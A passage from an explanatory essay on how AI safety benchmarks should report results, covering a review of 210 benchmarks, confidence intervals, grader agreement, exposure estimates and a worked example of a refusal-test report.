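Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that these habits are common. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative. Their main findings were:

| Feature | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty in some form | 198 (94%) |
| Uses a fixed, predefined dataset | 186 (89%) |
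| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail proportions | 166 (79%) |
| Uses isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 (68%) |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%) |

The 94% in the first row is less encouraging than it looks because most of these benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty in a disclaimer, and Yu and colleagues found that typical results are single estimates without confidence intervals. Few benchmarks use repeated runs. Some report a standard deviation, but it measures only variation within the test, not how well the score tracks real-world harm.

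The review also compares benchmarks with safety engineering, where standards can set a target probability of dangerous failure. A 95% pass mark is that kind of threshold only if someone has explained why a 5% failure rate is tolerable. That explanation depends partly on how severe the failures are, but only 14 of the 36 benchmarks with severity levels included a principled reason for them.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. This is a good way to estimate exposure, but their example contains an error. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism, which made up 0.79% of real conversations, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. The formula gives about 0.15% for violence and 0.90% for sexual content, but the published values are 1.15% and 0.12%, which reverses the order of the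 two categories. The corrected figures still support the broader point, since exposure is about 800 times higher for sexual content than for self-harm.

Their suggestion that benchmark failure rates are lower bounds on deployment risk is less convincing. It may hold for tests made of blunt, familiar requests, but it fails for tests built from unusually difficult cases, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, because ordinary users will usually trigger fewer failures than those tests do. An evaluator has to compare the test with real use before deciding whether the failure rate overstates or understates the risk.

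### How academic studies differ from system cards

Academic validation studies tend to describe their measurements in more detail. Stewart and colleagues report the leaderboard version, the date they accessed it, the exact versions of both graders and the rule for a pass. They fitted each statistical model from 20 random starting points on each of five splits of the data, and report the standard deviation across splits. The VERA-MH validation study gives intervals for agreement and shows how often graders used each label. With this information, readers can recalculate results and notice when a high coefficient is based on only a few unsafe responses.

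Developers are better placed than outsiders to find new failures. They can build tests from recent conversations, try models before release and write new tests after training, as OpenAI did for its test of blocked actions. But outsiders usually can't rerun a test based on private conversations, so the developer's account of the sample and the grading matters more.

The best report would combine the two. Developers could keep dangerous prompts secret and still publish, for each model, the number of failures, the number of independent scenarios, the counting rule and a check of the graders.

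### A worked report

Suppose a developer gives a release candidate and nine other models the same 400 harmful requests. The candidate fails two. Eight of the other models fail 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the last, Model J, fails 82. A weak report might read:

> Ten models took our 400-prompt refusal test. The mean pass rate was 97.5% (SD 6.3 points), and Cronbach's alpha was 0.99. The release candidate scored 99.5%. The test is highly reliable and shows that the candidate is safe.

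Every number in it is correct. The full version below adds a second run and expert checks to the same results. Two language models graded every reply. Experts then read all 400 of the candidate's replies and every reply from the other models that either grader had flagged.

| Part of the report | Full version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 400 single-turn requests in English, none a variant of another, with one reply each at the default temperature. | Readers need to know which requests and settings the result covers. |
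| Failure count | The candidate failed 2 of 400 requests, or 0.5% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.06% to 1.8%). | The interval shows that the true rate could be more than three times the observed one. |
| Severity | One unsafe reply vaguely outlined a scam, and the other gave usable steps for getting past an identity check. | Two failures can differ greatly in the harm they could cause. |
| Score distribution | Nine models failed between 0 and 4 requests, and Model J failed 82. | The mean of 97.5% doesn't describe any of the ten models. |
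| Grader agreement | For the nine models, both graders flagged 10 replies and only one flagged another 20, so agreement on unsafe replies was 0.50. Including J raises it to 0.86. | Raw agreement of 99.3% hid the graders' disagreement about most of the suspicious replies from the safer models. |
| Expert check | Experts found no failures in the candidate's replies that both graders had missed. They did not read the unflagged replies from other models, whose failure counts may be too low. | The final count should not depend on two graders who might share a blind spot. |
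| Reliability | Alpha is 0.99 with J and 0.00 without it. | The high value came from one model. |
| Precision at the top | The largest gap among the nine models is 0 failures against 4, with an exact paired p-value of 0.125. | The test can't put these nine models in order. |
| Repeat run | The candidate failed 3 requests in a second run, including one that it had failed before. | One weakness seems persistent, while the others may appear only occasionally. |
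| Claim supported | For single requests like these, the candidate's failure rate is probably below 2%. The test doesn't show that it is below 1%, that the candidate is safer than the other eight high-scoring models, or how it responds to persistent users. | "Safe" covers far more than 400 requests can test. |

Alpha is exactly zero without J because the other nine models failed 18 different requests, with no overlap.

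J's result belongs in the report once someone has read its failed replies and ruled out a technical fault.

### Choosing a statistic by purpose

The full report contains several statistics because readers may use it for different decisions. An evaluator with only one decision to make can report fewer of them.

| Purpose | Statistic to put first | Result in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Exact paired tests, with reliability calculated only for the models being ranked | J is worse than the rest, and the other nine are unresolved. |
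| Clearing a threshold | One-sided upper bound, compared with a limit fixed beforehand | The bound is 1.6%, which meets a limit of 2% but not 1%. |
| Tracking one model over time | Requests that the new version newly fails and newly passes | Six new failures and two repairs would give p = 0.29. |
| Bounding harm | Upper limit on the failure rate times the expected number of such requests, by severity | With 5,000 such requests a day, the interval allows about 3 to 90 unsafe replies. |

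**Ranking.** Nine models with 18 failures between them give little to work with, so a developer who needs a ranking should write harder requests.

**Thresholds.** A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have two or fewer failures in 400 requests about 24% of the time, so the candidate's result is weak evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. To support that claim with two failures, the developer would need about 630 requests.

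**Changes over time.** The developer should rerun the old version on the same requests with the current grader. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, datasets and graders change. Similar scores can also be hard to interpret. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says two newer models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. The commentator thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and evaluations to become more misleading. His worry is reasonable, but the scores can't confirm it, because the newer models couldn't have scored better where the older model already had no failures.

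**Harm.** The estimate of 3 to 90 unsafe replies assumes that real use resembles the test. Yu and colleagues roughly estimated that a 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests would cost a medium-sized platform about $10,000 a year in legal costs. They combined the failure rate with estimates of how often people make such requests, how often infringement leads to litigation and how large the damages are. Most of these inputs are uncertain, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing which ones matter.

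Exposure estimates shouldn't be used to rank models by safety. Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts was 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The gap arose largely because the researchers assigned ChatGPT 59% of platform use and Claude 3%. The estimate helps a health agency decide where to act first, but it isn't evidence that one model responds more safely.

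### Errors a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can find many mistakes without access to the prompts. These deserve particular attention:

- A report gives "0%" or "100%" without the number of responses, or counts many rewordings of one request as independent evidence.
- One rate counts single attempts, while the rate beside it counts a failure if any of several attempts succeeds.
- The evaluator collected attacks that worked on an older model, then used them to show that a newer model is safer. OpenAI acknowledges that its fixed jailbreak prompts, designed to defeat earlier models, put those models at a disadvantage.
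- A developer fixes a failure and retests the model only on the requests that revealed it.
- "Not statistically significant" or "within the margin of error" becomes "no worse". A small test can easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.
- Alpha, kappa or a correlation includes an outlying model, with no second value that leaves it out.
- Blank, cut-off or ungradable replies disappear from the total, or count as safe. Either choice can hide a problem if one model produces more of them.
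- The grader's validation data contain few unsafe replies, or come only from older models. Yu and colleagues report 77% exact agreement between their language-model grader and an expert, but on just 30 items, which gives an interval of about 59% to 88%.
- The numbers don't follow from the stated formula or settings. Recalculating two rows was enough to find the error in the exposure table, and OpenAI had to correct Astra's HealthBench scores after discovering that it had misconfigured the test.
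- The conclusion covers languages, long conversations or tools that the evaluator never tested.
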